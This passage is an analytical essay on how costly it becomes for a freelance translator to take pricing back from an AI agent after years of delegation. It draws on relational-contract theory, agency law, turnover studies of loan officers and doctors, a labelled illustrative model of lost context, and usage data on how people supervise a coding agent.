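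These findings are compatible because everyone in the second phase was new to the code. Borg and colleagues tested whether AI-assisted code is harder for a stranger to change, and found that it apparently wasn't. The other experiments found that people understood their own code less well when an AI had written much of it. Similarly, the agent's prices may be no more confusing than a human office manager's, but after delegating pricing for three years, the translator comes to them almost as a stranger. Borg and colleagues' experiment dates from late 2024, before coding agents were common, so it may not apply to code that an agent wrote largely by itself.

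### Asking the agent

The obvious objection is that the translator can ask the agent, which is still running the calendar and, unlike an employee who has left, can answer questions at any hour. A good answer about the law firm would give the agent's reason for cutting the rate to 12 cents (the late delivery in March), how long the cut was meant to last (three jobs), and the email in which the firm agreed to this, so that the translator could check.

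Asking is clearly a better way to find unfinished business than reading all the mail. If the translator has 200 clients and spends five minutes on each, asking takes about 17 hours, while reading takes 115. The translator could also ask only when a client writes, which spreads the work over months.

Checking the answers is harder. Suppose the agent lists nine outstanding promises, each with a link to an email. The translator can confirm all nine in a few minutes, but someone has to search the rest of the mail to be sure there isn't a tenth. Another agent could do that search, but the translator would then be relying on that agent in the same way.

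The reasons for a decision are even harder to check. The provider may have deleted or sealed the reasoning behind the 12 cents. Then the agent can only look at the same invoices as the translator and suggest a likely explanation. It might say that the law firm gets a lower rate because it sends work every month, which looks right because the invoices show monthly work. Someone who had dealt with the firm throughout might remember that the monthly work began only after the rate went down. The translator would need that context to notice the mistake, but asked the agent because they didn't have it.

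People may also be unable to use an explanation they have been given. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, the six students who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 64 percent on the questions, the lowest of the four prompting styles compared, although they knew about as much beforehand as the others. Students who turned the task into specific technical instructions averaged 74 percent. This result doesn't support the idea that asking for an explanation is enough, but six students are too few to settle the matter, and they may have asked because they were already lost.

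The translator could make better use of the agent by following Naur's compiler example, in which the second group made its own proposals and the first group told it what was wrong with them. The translator would choose a price first and then ask the agent for objections. The translator can check some objections, such as a discount already promised, by reading the relevant email. Others, such as a warning that a client will walk away, are the agent's judgment. The translator has to decide how much weight to give these, because always giving way would leave the agent setting the prices.

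## Relationships and promises that do not pass to a successor

Whether the law firm would leave over a higher price depends on what people at the firm expect and how much they trust the translator. The agent can record a guess, but only the firm knows, so part of the context a successor needs is in other people's heads. The publisher believes it has a deal. The client who puts up with late delivery may believe its patience earns it something, such as a quick answer when it has a rush job. The translator can take over the mailbox in a day, but the clients will judge the translator by the expectations they formed while dealing with the agent.

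### Agreements that no outsider can enforce

Economists call an understanding of this sort a relational contract. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, define it as an informal agreement sustained by the value of the future relationship. A formal contract has to set out its terms in advance in a form that a court can check, but a relational contract can depend on things that only the two parties see or that would cost too much to write down.

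Suppose the law firm agreed to send regular work in return for a good price. A court would struggle to decide how much work is regular or which price is good, but either side would notice if the other stopped trying to keep the agreement. Informal agreements can fill important gaps even in very long formal contracts, as they did in a 1,700-page contract between General Motors and the United Auto Workers that Baker and colleagues mention.

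Because no court enforces a relational contract, each side must lose more by breaking it than it gains. Gibbons and Henderson (2012), in *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities*, give the condition. In each period, a party earns C if it cooperates, D if it breaks the agreement while the other side still cooperates, and P once cooperation has collapsed, where D is more than C and C is more than P. Breaking the agreement gains D − C once and loses C − P in every later period. Keeping it pays if

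r < (C − P) / (D − C)

where r is the rate at which the party discounts the future. The rate is higher if the relationship is likely to end soon.

Suppose the law firm sends one 12,000-word contract a month. At the agreed 12 cents a word, the translator earns $1,440. Charging 14 cents would bring in $1,680 once, after which the firm would leave and the translator would fill the time with other work. If that work brings in $1,200 a month, the translator would gain $240 once and lose $240 every month afterward, so keeping the agreement pays at any discount rate below 100 percent a month. If it brings in $1,428, the monthly loss is only $12, and keeping the agreement pays only at a discount rate below 5 percent a month.

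This calculation assumes the firm would leave, but the invoices don't show whether it would. Gibbons and Henderson point out that when both sides cooperate, nobody sees what happens after a breach, so the parties have to infer it. Three years of friendly emails contain little evidence of how the firm would react to a higher price.

They also distinguish task knowledge, which is what a party is supposed to do, from relational knowledge, which is what the other side could do to keep or break its promise and what each side would gain or lose. "Charge this firm 12 cents" is task knowledge and fits in a note. To manage the relationship, the translator also needs to know how much work the firm owes in return, how to tell if it has stopped keeping its promise, and what it might do if it felt cheated.

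### Two readings of the same promise

An informal promise can fail because one side doesn't believe the other will keep it, which Gibbons and Henderson call a problem of credibility, or because the two sides understand it differently, which they call a problem of clarity. The translator probably inherits some credibility, since clients have been dealing with the translator's business all along. But a shared understanding of the promise is harder to inherit for someone who took no part in the conversation.

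Their example is the takeover of the American investment bank First Boston by Credit Suisse. The whole industry did badly for two years, and the bank paid low bonuses, similar to those at rival banks. In the third year, the bank did better than before but worse than its rivals. Credit Suisse paid bonuses that were higher than in the previous two years but lower than the rivals', and many prominent bankers left. The bankers had understood the policy to be "match the market", while the Swiss owners had understood it to be "pay for performance". The two policies had produced the same bonuses for the first two years, so nobody had noticed the difference.

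The publisher and the translator could also understand the ten percent discount differently. It might come off the standard rate of 14 cents a word or off the price the publisher last paid. If the publisher last paid 13 cents, the discounted rate would be either 12.6 or 11.7 cents, a difference of $810 on a book of 90,000 words. They may also disagree about whether 60,000 words is a long book. They may not notice these ambiguities in the agent's email until an order arrives that nobody had in mind when the agent wrote it.

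Better notes would only partly have prevented this, because the parties themselves may not know what they have agreed. Oliver Williamson, who described the fundamental transformation, once called relational contracts "deals that start when you sign them", according to an essay by Gibbons. For decades, Lincoln Electric, an American manufacturer, had paid its Cleveland workers bonuses that both sides considered fair. When its new foreign operations lost money, nobody knew whether a fair bonus depended on profits in Cleveland or in the whole company. Management based the bonuses on Cleveland's profits and had to borrow money to pay them.

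Shared history also affects how people interpret mistakes. In a model by Sylvain Chassang that Gibbons and Henderson describe, a customer can't at first tell bad luck from lack of effort, so it withholds business for a while after every poor result. Once the customer has seen an approach succeed, it knows the approach is sound and can overlook a later failure. A client might therefore forgive a late delivery under the agent's usual arrangement but not under one the translator has just introduced.

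### What the law makes of an agent's promises

The translator is unlikely to escape the publisher's discount just by pointing out that no human approved it. Under ordinary agency law, principals are bound by what they authorised a delegate to do and by what they led others reasonably to believe they had authorised. An AI program is not a legal person, so it generally can't be an agent in this legal sense, but a court can treat its messages as the user's own. The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, provides that electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual reviewed what they did.

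In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal applied similar reasoning to a chatbot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and the chatbot on the airline's website told him he could book a flight and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's policy, which ruled out such claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him.

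British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, rejected that argument. It held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one against the other. It ordered the airline to pay him about C$812, including C$650.88 in damages.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned careless misinformation rather than a discount that a program had negotiated. But it suggests that a business has a weak defence if it blames software that it provided for its customers to use.

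The translator may have a better defence. In common-law countries, a promise made for nothing in return is usually not enforceable. If the agent offered the ten percent as a favour, the translator could perhaps withdraw it before the publisher ordered anything, unless the publisher had already relied on it. But the translator could then lose the publisher's trust and far more money than the $1,260 the discount is worth. The law firm's expectation of a good price may not be legally enforceable, but failing to meet it could be even more expensive.

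Taking back a decision doesn't immediately end the agent's apparent authority either. The agent will keep writing to clients about schedules from the address from which they have received prices for three years. If it mentions a price in passing, a client who doesn't know about the change could reasonably rely on it, so the translator has to tell the clients as well as the agent.

### Loan officers who went on leave

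Drexler and Schoar (2014), in *Do Relationships Matter?*, measured what happens when a loan officer who holds the relationship with a client is suddenly absent. They used data on 187,000 clients and 480 loan officers in small-business lending at BancoEstado, a Chilean bank, from 2006 to 2008. The loans were in effect unsecured. A central department rated each client's risk from hard information, meaning facts that anyone can record and check. The loan officer estimated how much the client could repay, partly from soft information such as the impression gained by visiting the business.

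New clients went to whichever officer was free and usually stayed with them. Drexler and Schoar followed each client over time and compared months when the officer was there with months when the officer was away or had left for good. They also controlled for changes that affected all clients in the same month.

Normally, a client had a 5.98 percent chance of getting a new loan from the bank in a given month. The officer's absence lowered it by 1.18 percentage points, or about a fifth. Replacement officers approved fewer applications, but clients also submitted about 13 percent fewer. Some of the loss therefore came from clients, and better records at the bank might not have prevented that part. Clients who had been paying on time also became about a fifth more likely to miss a payment. Interest rates on new loans did not change significantly.

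The effect depended on why the officer was absent. The table gives changes in percentage points.

| Reason for absence | Officers | Monthly chance of a new loan | Chance of missing a payment | Chance of default if already over 60 days late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sickness | 32 | −1.19 | +0.95 | No significant change |
| Maternity leave | 33 | −1.03 | +0.76 | +8.54 |
| Dismissal | 26 | −1.77 | +0.92 | +12.28 |
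| Resignation | 15 | Almost no change | +1.16 | No increase |

Sickness gives the clearest evidence, because the officers had no time to prepare. Their clients also became 2.15 points more likely to borrow from another bank, which suggests that many were still good risks. Clients lost more when their prospects depended more on soft information. The fall in new loans was largest for the smallest and lowest-rated borrowers, at 2.56 points, and being a larger borrower offset 1.38 points of that.

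Officers who resigned usually gave a few weeks' notice, and most had offers from other banks. Chilean loan officers work in a small market where people know each other, so those leaving had a reason to hand over their clients properly. After they left, their clients' chances of getting a loan hardly changed, even for borrowers with the weakest records. Drexler and Schoar conclude that these officers briefed their replacements well.

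That is plausible, but Drexler and Schoar inferred the briefings from the results rather than observing them, and there were only 15 resignations. Late payments also rose more after resignations than after any other kind of absence, so something seems to have been lost. They suggest that this was a temporary adjustment problem, since defaults did not follow.

Notice alone evidently doesn't guarantee a smooth transfer. Maternity leave gave the bank months of warning, much more than a resignation, yet lending fell almost as much as when officers were sick. Part of the explanation is that clients borrowed more in the month before the leave began. The officers seem to have dealt with their clients' needs early instead of relying on a replacement to understand them. A stand-in for four or five months may also have had little reason to get to know the clients.

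Dismissals are weaker evidence about lost knowledge. Defaults were already rising in the month before an officer was dismissed, and approvals fell most for clients who had been with that officer longest. Drexler and Schoar suspect that some of these officers had been renewing bad loans to hide earlier mistakes. If so, the bank was better off when the new officer refused to renew them.

### Patients who lost their doctor

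When a loan officer is away, the bank still has the client's file. The relationship is harder to separate from the file when a doctor leaves, because patients often have to find a new practice too. Adrienne Sabety, Anupam Jena and Michael Barnett studied 359,470 patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people. They compared patients whose primary care doctor had stopped practising with similar patients whose doctor had not, according to I.M. Matters' *Losing a primary care physician led to more use of specialty* (2020).

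In the first year after losing their doctor, patients made 18.4 percent fewer primary care visits, 6.2 percent more specialist visits and 17.8 percent more urgent care visits, and spending rose by $189 per patient. The changes were larger when the doctor had worked alone, with spending up by $260. The shift away from primary care persisted into the second year. These patients may have lost a relationship, a convenient clinic and easy access to their records at once, so the figures don't show how much each loss mattered.

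Schwab's study of military doctors better isolates the effect of losing a doctor, because patients generally kept the same clinic, record and insurance. Costs rose by 3 to 5 percent on average, though this could also be because a clinic short of a doctor serves everybody worse.

Schwab dealt with this partly by comparing patients in the same clinic at the same time. He also compared patients who had seen their assigned doctor in the two years before the deployment with the roughly one third who had not, and who therefore had no working relationship to lose. Care increased mostly among patients who had seen the doctor, which suggests that the cause was the loss of the relationship rather than general disruption. The comparison isn't perfect, since people who don't see their doctor tend to be healthier.

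The cost of care rose by 22 percent for patients with diabetes and by about 11 percent for patients who had used the most care in the previous year. For patients with several illnesses, each specialist visit involved about 14 percent more billable work, apparently because the doctor who had coordinated their care was gone. How recently patients had seen their doctor mattered more than how long they had known the doctor, at least among relationships of roughly two to four years. For the translator, this suggests starting with clients who have jobs in progress rather than the longest-standing clients.

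The published version of Schwab's study found no reduction in hospital stays or emergency visits from the extra care. Sabety's dissertation, *Essays on the Institutional Design of Health Care Markets*, estimates that when Medicare patients lose a primary care doctor, there are about 50 more deaths per 100,000 people, because patients turn to specialists they already know, who provide less preventive care. Her published study, as described in *Immeasurable Excellence* (2025), also found more deaths, emergency visits and hospital stays in the year after a doctor left. Schwab may have found no such harm because his patients were much younger, with an average age of 31, and could not see a specialist without a referral.

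In Sweden, losing a doctor mattered much less. Ellegård, Kjellsson and Monsees (2025), in *Left by a Trusted Physician and Colleague*, followed 21,737 patients in the country's southernmost region after their doctors, 323 in all, left. Swedish patients register with a group practice, where every doctor can read their records. These patients had seen their main doctor at about three-quarters of their visits, so they knew other doctors there too.

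Ellegård and colleagues compared patients whose doctor had left with two other groups. The comparison with patients at practices where no doctor had left measures the combined effect of losing a doctor and having a busier practice. Patients at the same practice whose own doctor had stayed went through the same busy period, so the comparison with them isolates the effect of the broken relationship. In this second comparison, patients who lost their doctor had about 10 percent fewer phone calls with a doctor, and no significant change in hospital stays, prescriptions for chronic conditions or specialist visits. Most of the other changes, such as more visits to nurses, came from the heavier workload.

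The Swedish result is good evidence that a relationship matters less if several people share it, but it may understate the effect of losing a relationship, because the comparison group was losing continuity too. The share of visits with the most familiar doctor fell by about 25 percentage points among patients whose doctor left, and by 15 points among patients at practices that had lost nobody. The study therefore mostly measures the effect of losing somewhat more continuity than usual, rather than all of it.

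The translator's arrangement was the opposite of Sweden's. One agent handled every client's prices, and nobody else knew anything about the deals.

### When a new pair of eyes helps

A change of doctor can also be good for patients. In *Discontinuity in Care*, Simonsen, Skipper and colleagues (2019) studied what happened when practices closed in Denmark, using records that link everyone in the country to a family doctor. Patients who moved to a new doctor began treatment for some chronic conditions that their old doctor may have missed.

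Aarhus University's *Getting a new physician could be good for your health* explains that changing doctors itself mattered more than any differences in how the doctors practised, such as how readily they prescribed. A doctor who sees the same patient for years may stop noticing a gradual change that a new doctor would see at once. Niels Skipper, one of the researchers, says changing doctors could be "a huge advantage" for patients.

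The benefit doesn't appear everywhere. Schwab found no sign that extra outpatient care prevented emergencies, and the Swedish patients received no more cancer diagnoses than the comparison groups. Ellegård and colleagues suggest that Swedish patients see new doctors so often that one more makes no difference. They also cite research in which doctors found more illness because they made an extra effort before leaving, much like the Chilean officers who arranged loans before maternity leave. Some of the benefit attributed to a successor's fresh view may therefore come from the predecessor's extra work before leaving.

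Still, the Danish finding is an objection to treating all lost context as a loss. The agent may have kept charging the law firm 12 cents after the reason for the discount had disappeared. A translator who reads the account for the first time might ask why a client that now sends two jobs a year pays the rate for monthly work. Rebuilding context takes a lot of work, but some of that work would have been worth doing even if the agent had stayed.

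A successor who reads all the old notes first may lose the benefit of a fresh look by adopting the predecessor's assumptions, as the models in Choi and colleagues' experiment did when they inherited another model's record. Naming a price before consulting the agent guards against this on questions of judgment, such as what the law firm's business is worth, but it would not reveal that the publisher already has a promise in writing.

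### What changes when the delegate is an AI agent

The translator's agent is most like the Chilean officers who resigned, because there is time to prepare. The translator has one advantage over the officers' bank, because the agent is still available to answer questions, unlike an officer who has joined a competitor.

The incentive to brief a successor well is less certain. Resigning officers cared about their reputations in a small profession, but an AI agent has no career to protect, and its provider may earn less once the translator needs it for fewer tasks. The provider still benefits from keeping the translator happy with the scheduling, but that is a weaker reason to produce a thorough account of every client.

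Less soft information should disappear when an agent stops than when a loan officer leaves. A loan officer who visited a shop may never have written down what the visit was like. The translator's agent has dealt with clients in writing, so the messages it learned from still exist unless someone has deleted them. Its interpretation of those messages may be lost, for example that a certain client's short replies mean the client is busy, not annoyed.

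Personal loyalty may be a smaller problem too. Clients in Chile applied for fewer loans when their officer was away, and some patients seem to have trusted a new doctor less. But the translator's clients may have no attachment to the agent, and some may have thought they were writing to the translator. A few might be pleased to hear from a person. Clients could still be attached to the service, and one used to getting a quote at midnight will notice if it now takes until the following afternoon.

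The studies of people are least helpful when the agent dealt mainly with other agents. Suppose the publisher also uses an agent to buy translations, and the two agents agreed on the ten percent discount. The publisher's staff may know no more about it than the translator does. The two sides could have each agent list the terms of the agreement and then compare the lists, which would be tedious for people but quick for software. This would reveal a disagreement about a stated term, such as which rate the discount applies to, but it might not reveal different assumptions about how much future business the discount was meant to secure.

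A relational contract also depends on each side remembering how the other behaved. If the publisher replaces its buying agent and the new agent has no record of past dealings, it may give the translator no credit for three years of reliable work when choosing between them and a cheaper stranger. The translator could then lose the relationship without having done anything differently.

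## How the reversal cost changes over time

If the translator had taken pricing back after six months instead of three years, there would have been fewer promises to look for and fewer odd prices to explain. Waiting makes the job bigger, but not necessarily by the same amount every month. Nobody seems to have measured this for AI agents, so the model below, including its numbers, is invented for illustration.

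### A rising cost with a ceiling

Suppose that each month of delegated pricing produces a hours of context that the translator lacks. An hour here means an hour of briefing, the time the translator would need to find out about something, understand it and remember it. Some of this context also stops mattering, for example when a contact at the law firm leaves or the publisher uses up its discount. If a share d of the stock goes stale each month, the stock after t months is

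S(t) = (a/d)(1 − e^(−dt))

The stock stops growing at a/d hours, when new context only replaces what goes stale. The table assumes that a is 3 hours, d is 0.05 (about 5 percent a month), and an hour of the translator's time is worth $40.

| Months delegated | Hours to rebuild | Reversal cost | Monthly gain that repays it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16 | $622 | $52 |
| 12 | 27 | $1,083 | $90 |
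| 36 | 50 | $2,003 | $167 |
| No limit | 60 | $2,400 | $200 |

The last column is the reversal cost divided by twelve. After three years, the translator recovers the cost of taking pricing back within a year only if setting prices personally is worth at least $167 a month more to them than leaving it to the agent, after subtracting the value of the time it takes.

If the task stays the same, the reversal cost rises fast and then levels off. More than half of the three-year cost builds up in the first year, and the third year adds only eight hours.

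The ceiling is much less certain than the early part of the curve, because context goes stale at different rates. The publisher's discount disappears the day the publisher uses it, but a client's patience with late delivery may last a decade. If one of the three hours added each month went stale at only 1 percent a month, the ceiling would be 140 hours instead of 60, but the stock after three years would still be only 64 hours.

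If clients changed faster, old knowledge would matter less, but the translator would also have more to learn. If a and d both doubled, the ceiling would stay at 60 hours, and the translator would fall 27 hours behind in six months instead of twelve. In the model, stale context drops out without taking any of the translator's time. In practice, the translator may have to read about last year's discount to learn that it has expired.

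Economists have applied the same arithmetic to sellers. *When does quality beat data?* (Halaburda, Markovich and Yehezkel, 2026) models platforms that pool data from all their users and retain only a fraction γ of the old data's value each period. A platform that gains one unit of data per period can approach but never exceed 1/(1 − γ) units. If 95 percent survives, the limit is twenty periods' worth of data, just as the translator's 60 hours is twenty months' worth of context.

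### What the translator once knew

The calculation so far assumes that the translator forgets nothing. On the first day of delegation, a translator who had been in business for years would know every client and hold the full 60 hours of current context. The agent's work then gradually replaces that context. After t months, 60e^(−dt) hours of what the translator knew is still true, and the remaining hours are the gap in the table.

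People also forget things that are still true. If the translator forgets a share f each month, the gap becomes 60(1 − e^(−(d+f)t)). Forgetting makes the gap grow faster but doesn't raise its limit of 60, because the translator can't forget more than they knew.

The best-known estimates of f come from research on organisational forgetting, the loss of a company's production experience over time. In 1990, Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple estimated that American shipyards building Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War lost about a quarter of their experience every month, which would leave about 3 percent after a year without production. In 2000, Lanier Benkard estimated that Lockheed lost nearly 40 percent of its experience building the L-1011 airliner each year.

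Later work has cast doubt on both. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used primary records in the US National Archives and found that the shipyards' rates of forgetting were much lower and "may well be zero". Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, describes how Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, two of whom had worked on costs at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas, similarly challenged the aircraft evidence. They looked at strikes, when the usual workers were away but supervisors kept the line going. Costs rose slightly around each strike and soon returned to normal. Kleiner and colleagues attributed the small rise to individual workers being out of practice. They argue that much of what earlier researchers had called forgetting came from ordinary problems such as parts shortages.

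The most useful study for the translator is *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (David and Brachet, 2011), which analysed nearly 140,000 ambulance calls to injured people in Mississippi. David and Brachet measured how long each call took and how much experience the crew and the company had. Only about a quarter of a company's experience remained after a year. By following individual paramedics, they separated the experience lost when people left from the experience that faded in those who stayed. Companies lost about 40 percent of their experience every three months to staff turnover and 23 percent to fading.

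The translator hasn't left the business, so only the second figure applies. A person who forgets 23 percent a quarter would retain about 35 percent of what they knew after a year. In the model, forgetting at that rate raises the gap from 16 to 34 hours after six months and from 27 to 48 after a year. After three years, it raises the gap only from 50 to almost 60, because most of what the translator knew would be out of date by then anyway. Forgetting therefore matters most for people who reverse a decision early.

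The 23 percent rate is probably too high for the translator. David and Brachet measured how fast crews worked, which depends mostly on skill, and skills at fixed sequences of steps fade especially quickly. Their method also doesn't separate forgetting from old experience becoming less relevant, so adding their rate to d partly counts the same loss twice. People also usually relearn things faster than they first learned them. And losing a lot of experience may do little harm. A paramedic with 50 percent more experience finished a call only about 40 seconds sooner, when the average call took 36 minutes. For the translator, forgetting one client's standing discount could do more harm than forgetting a lot about pricing in general.

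### More tasks, and links between them

The ceiling holds only if the agent's job stays the same. Suppose that after a year the translator also lets the agent negotiate deadlines and contract terms, and that this doubles the new context to 6 hours a month. After three years, the translator would be 92 hours behind instead of 50, and taking everything back would cost about $3,700. The ceiling would rise to 120 hours. If the translator kept adding tasks, the ceiling would keep rising and the cost would never level off.

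People seem to be giving agents a wider range of work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 percent, while the share spent running and deploying software rose from 14 to 21 percent. Writing and data analysis together roughly doubled to 20 percent. The value of an average session, based on comparison with freelance job postings, rose 27 percent. These figures include new users, so they don't show that any one person gave the agent more work.

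Tasks also affect one another. A low price for a rush job may make sense only because the agent had found a free week, and that week may have been free because another client had agreed to wait. Among n decisions there are n(n − 1)/2 possible links between pairs, so three decisions have up to 3 links and ten have up to 45. If understanding each link took half an hour, three decisions could add 1.5 hours to the briefing, and ten could add 22.5 hours.

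That is an upper limit, since most pairs of decisions hardly affect each other. The agent's choice of invoice template, for example, has little to do with delivery dates. But the pairs that do matter, such as pricing and scheduling, also make it harder to take back only some of the decisions. If the translator takes back k of n linked decisions, k(n − k) pairs are split between the translator and the agent, who have to coordinate on each. With ten linked decisions, taking back one splits 9 pairs, taking back five splits 25, and taking back all ten splits none. Someone who takes decisions back one at a time should therefore expect coordination to get harder before it gets easier.

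### How closely experienced users watch

The gap grows more slowly if the translator monitors the agent. If approving every quote taught the translator half of what was new, a would be 1.5 hours a month and the ceiling would be 30 hours. If the translator then stopped approving quotes, the gap would start growing towards 60 hours.

The best data on how supervision changes come from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares newer and more experienced users of Claude Code, which by default asks the user to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn is one stretch of work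 between the user's messages.)

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent rather than a loss of interest. New users check each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. The experienced users' approach may catch errors well, but it probably keeps them less informed about context. They would have no reason to stop at the law firm's 12 cents, which looks like an ordinary quote, whereas someone who approves every quote would see it.

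The reasons for interrupting are more encouraging. In about a third of cases, the user was supplying missing technical context or correcting the agent, so these users still knew things the agent didn't. Another 7 percent wanted to do the next step themselves, such as testing the program, and a further 7 percent had enough help to continue alone. These are small cases of taking work back, and presumably easy ones, because the work was only minutes old.

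People who reach 750 sessions within a few months are heavy users who may have trusted the agent more from the start, so the comparison doesn't show how much any one person relaxed. Programmers' habits also may not carry over to pricing, where there is no test to run and a bad quote may be noticed only months later, if ever. But Anthropic also found less human involvement in harder work across its other customers' agents. People were involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on complex ones. If that pattern holds more widely, people see least of the work that would take longest to explain.

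What the principal knows also affects how well the agent performs. In the study of changing tasks on Claude Code, Anthropic found that people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. A model rated how well each user understood the task. Success was verified by evidence such as passing tests in 15 percent of sessions led by novices, compared with 28 to 33 percent of those led by users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code 19 percent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else.

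A translator who loses touch with the clients might therefore find it harder to take pricing back and also give the agent worse instructions. The data support this only indirectly, since they compare different people and don't track anyone whose knowledge faded. Most of the difference was between novices and intermediate users, so a translator who has forgotten a little might direct the agent nearly as well as before.

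### Delegated for a small gain, taken back after a large loss

Suppose the translator spent two hours setting up the agent, at a cost of $80. Spread over a year, that is about $7 a month, so delegating looked worthwhile if it gained the translator more than $7 a month. After three years, taking pricing back makes sense only if the agent loses the translator more than $167 a month. Anywhere between a $7 gain and a $167 loss, pricing stays with whichever of them already handles it.

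Economists call this range a zone of inaction. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the theory in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*, which deals with decisions that are expensive to undo. Dixit's earlier article, *Investment and Hysteresis* (1992), describes how companies wait to invest until the price of their product is well above its average cost. Once in business, they may absorb losses for long periods before they leave. Hysteresis is an effect that outlasts its cause. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* shows mathematically that the zone tends to widen as unrecoverable costs grow.

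The translator's reversal costs grow with time. After six months, a loss of $52 a month was enough to justify taking pricing back, but after three years the loss had to reach $167 a month. The translator could therefore stay with a service in the third year that would have been worth leaving in the first.

Uncertainty can widen the zone further. Suppose the agent's prices get worse after three years and now lose the translator $300 a month, and that there is a one-in-four chance that next month's update will fix the problem. Taking pricing back costs about $2,000. Over the next twelve months, the translator has these choices:

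| Choice | Expected cost over twelve months |
|---|---|
| Keep the agent whatever happens | $2,775 |
| Take pricing back now | $2,000 |
| Wait a month, then take it back if the update fails | $1,800 |

Waiting costs the least, although taking pricing back now would cost less than keeping the agent for good. If there were no chance of a fix, the translator should take pricing back once the loss exceeded $167 a month. With a one-in-four chance of a fix next month, the translator should wait unless the loss is above $500.

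The same argument can apply again the next month. If every update had a one-in-four chance of fixing the problem, a fix would take four months on average, and the translator would lose $1,200 in the meantime. That is still less than $2,000, so the translator could reasonably keep waiting and never take pricing back. Several failed updates should make the translator less hopeful. But the translator has no other reason to hurry, because after three years another month with the agent adds only half an hour to the briefing, compared with three hours in the first month.

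More uncertainty doesn't always lead to more waiting. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* finds that the effect of volatility depends on the kind of process that causes it, and that longer-lasting shocks make well-established firms more likely to leave. If the translator's agent got worse because the provider had permanently moved to a cheaper model, the translator would have little reason to delay switching.

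People may also stay put without weighing any of this. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, argues that people settle into a way of delegating and checking that works well enough, and change it only when errors convince them that the model is unreliable. This is theory, with no data on actual users, but it offers a different reason why people react only to large losses, which is that small ones don't get their attention. In principle, making it easier to take over pricing would distinguish the two explanations. It would change the decision of a translator deterred by the reversal cost, but not of one who hadn't noticed that anything was wrong.

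### Counting the cost on the first day

The right to reverse a decision is worth something even to a person who never uses it. Financial economists would call it an option, like the right to buy a share later at a set price. Benaroch, Dai and Kauffman (2010), in *Should We Go Our Own Way?*, apply option pricing to contracts for computer services that let the client switch vendors or bring the work in-house. In their model, the client brings the work back when its demand reaches a trigger level, which depends on how much demand fluctuates and on the vendor's usage-based fees. They also work out how far a vendor can benefit from bearing the cost of offering this flexibility.

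A company can negotiate the terms of its exit before it signs, but the translator's option to leave has no agreed price. Leaving would have cost almost nothing in the first week but costs $2,003 after three years, so the option has become less valuable.

A far-sighted translator would therefore have added the expected cost of a later reversal to the agent's price on the first day. Suppose there was a 30 percent chance of wanting pricing back after three years. The expected cost is about $600, or $17 a month over the 36 months. The translator should also count losses too small to justify taking pricing back. Suppose there was a one-in-five chance that the agent would do $100 a month worse than the translator would alone, throughout the third year. Taking pricing back at the start of that year would cost about $1,700, so the translator would keep the agent and lose $1,200. That adds an expected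 $240, or nearly $7 a month, though no one would see the loss as a reversal cost because no reversal takes place.

In total, the agent would have to be worth about $23 a month more than its fee, plus the small cost of setting it up. Many agents would easily be worth that much. If this one saved the translator five hours a month, worth $200, the reversal cost would hardly affect the choice to use it. But the reversal cost would make it not worth handing over a decision just to save a few minutes a week.

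The arithmetic is simple, but the translator can't do it on the first day because they can't know how much context the agent will gather, especially from mail they won't read. A trial month shows whether the agent sets good prices, but it doesn't help much to estimate the later cost of going back. Going back after one month would cost only about $117, which makes the arrangement look easy to undo. The freedom to cancel the subscription at any time may add to that impression.

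The likelihood that the translator will want the decision back is even harder to guess, because it depends on the provider's future prices and models and on how the translator will feel about the work in three years. People also usually hand over decisions one at a time, and each step seems small. But the tenth decision may be linked to all nine of the others, so it can add more to the reversal cost than the first did.

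### Better explanations and better service

The reversal cost could also fall while the agent is still doing the work. If a new version of the agent explained things twice as clearly, the 50 hours of briefing might immediately drop to 25. This is a serious objection to the idea that the cost always rises. Agents already volunteer some of the information the principal would need. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer the user a choice between approaches. A translator asked to choose between two prices for the law firm would at least learn that there was a decision to make. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

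But better explanations can shorten only part of the work. Suppose 20 of the 50 hours go on things the agent can't do for the translator, such as deciding how much a loyal client's goodwill is worth. Halving the other 30 would leave 35 hours. The agent also can't recover a reason that the provider has deleted, however well it explains things. And an agent that explains itself well is likely to be good at other things, so the translator may give it more to do. If the briefing for each decision took half as long but the agent made twice as many decisions, the translator would be back at 50 hours, with more links to understand. Whether clearer explanations will save more time than wider use adds is an open question, and the data on Claude Code don't settle it.

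A high reversal cost may also simply result from good service. An office manager who has run a small firm well for twenty years is very hard to replace, but few owners would see that as a reason not to have hired one. Two translators who are both 50 hours behind have the same reversal cost of $2,003, but one gains $150 a month from the agent and the other loses $100 a month. Both keep it. The reversal cost does the first translator no harm at present, but it costs the second $1,200 a year, because that translator would take pricing back if doing so were free.

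The size of the switching cost alone isn't enough to tell whether anyone is worse off, but it does determine how far the service can decline before the principal switches. The first translator's gain could turn into a loss after a price rise or a change of model, and by then switching would already require 50 hours of briefing.

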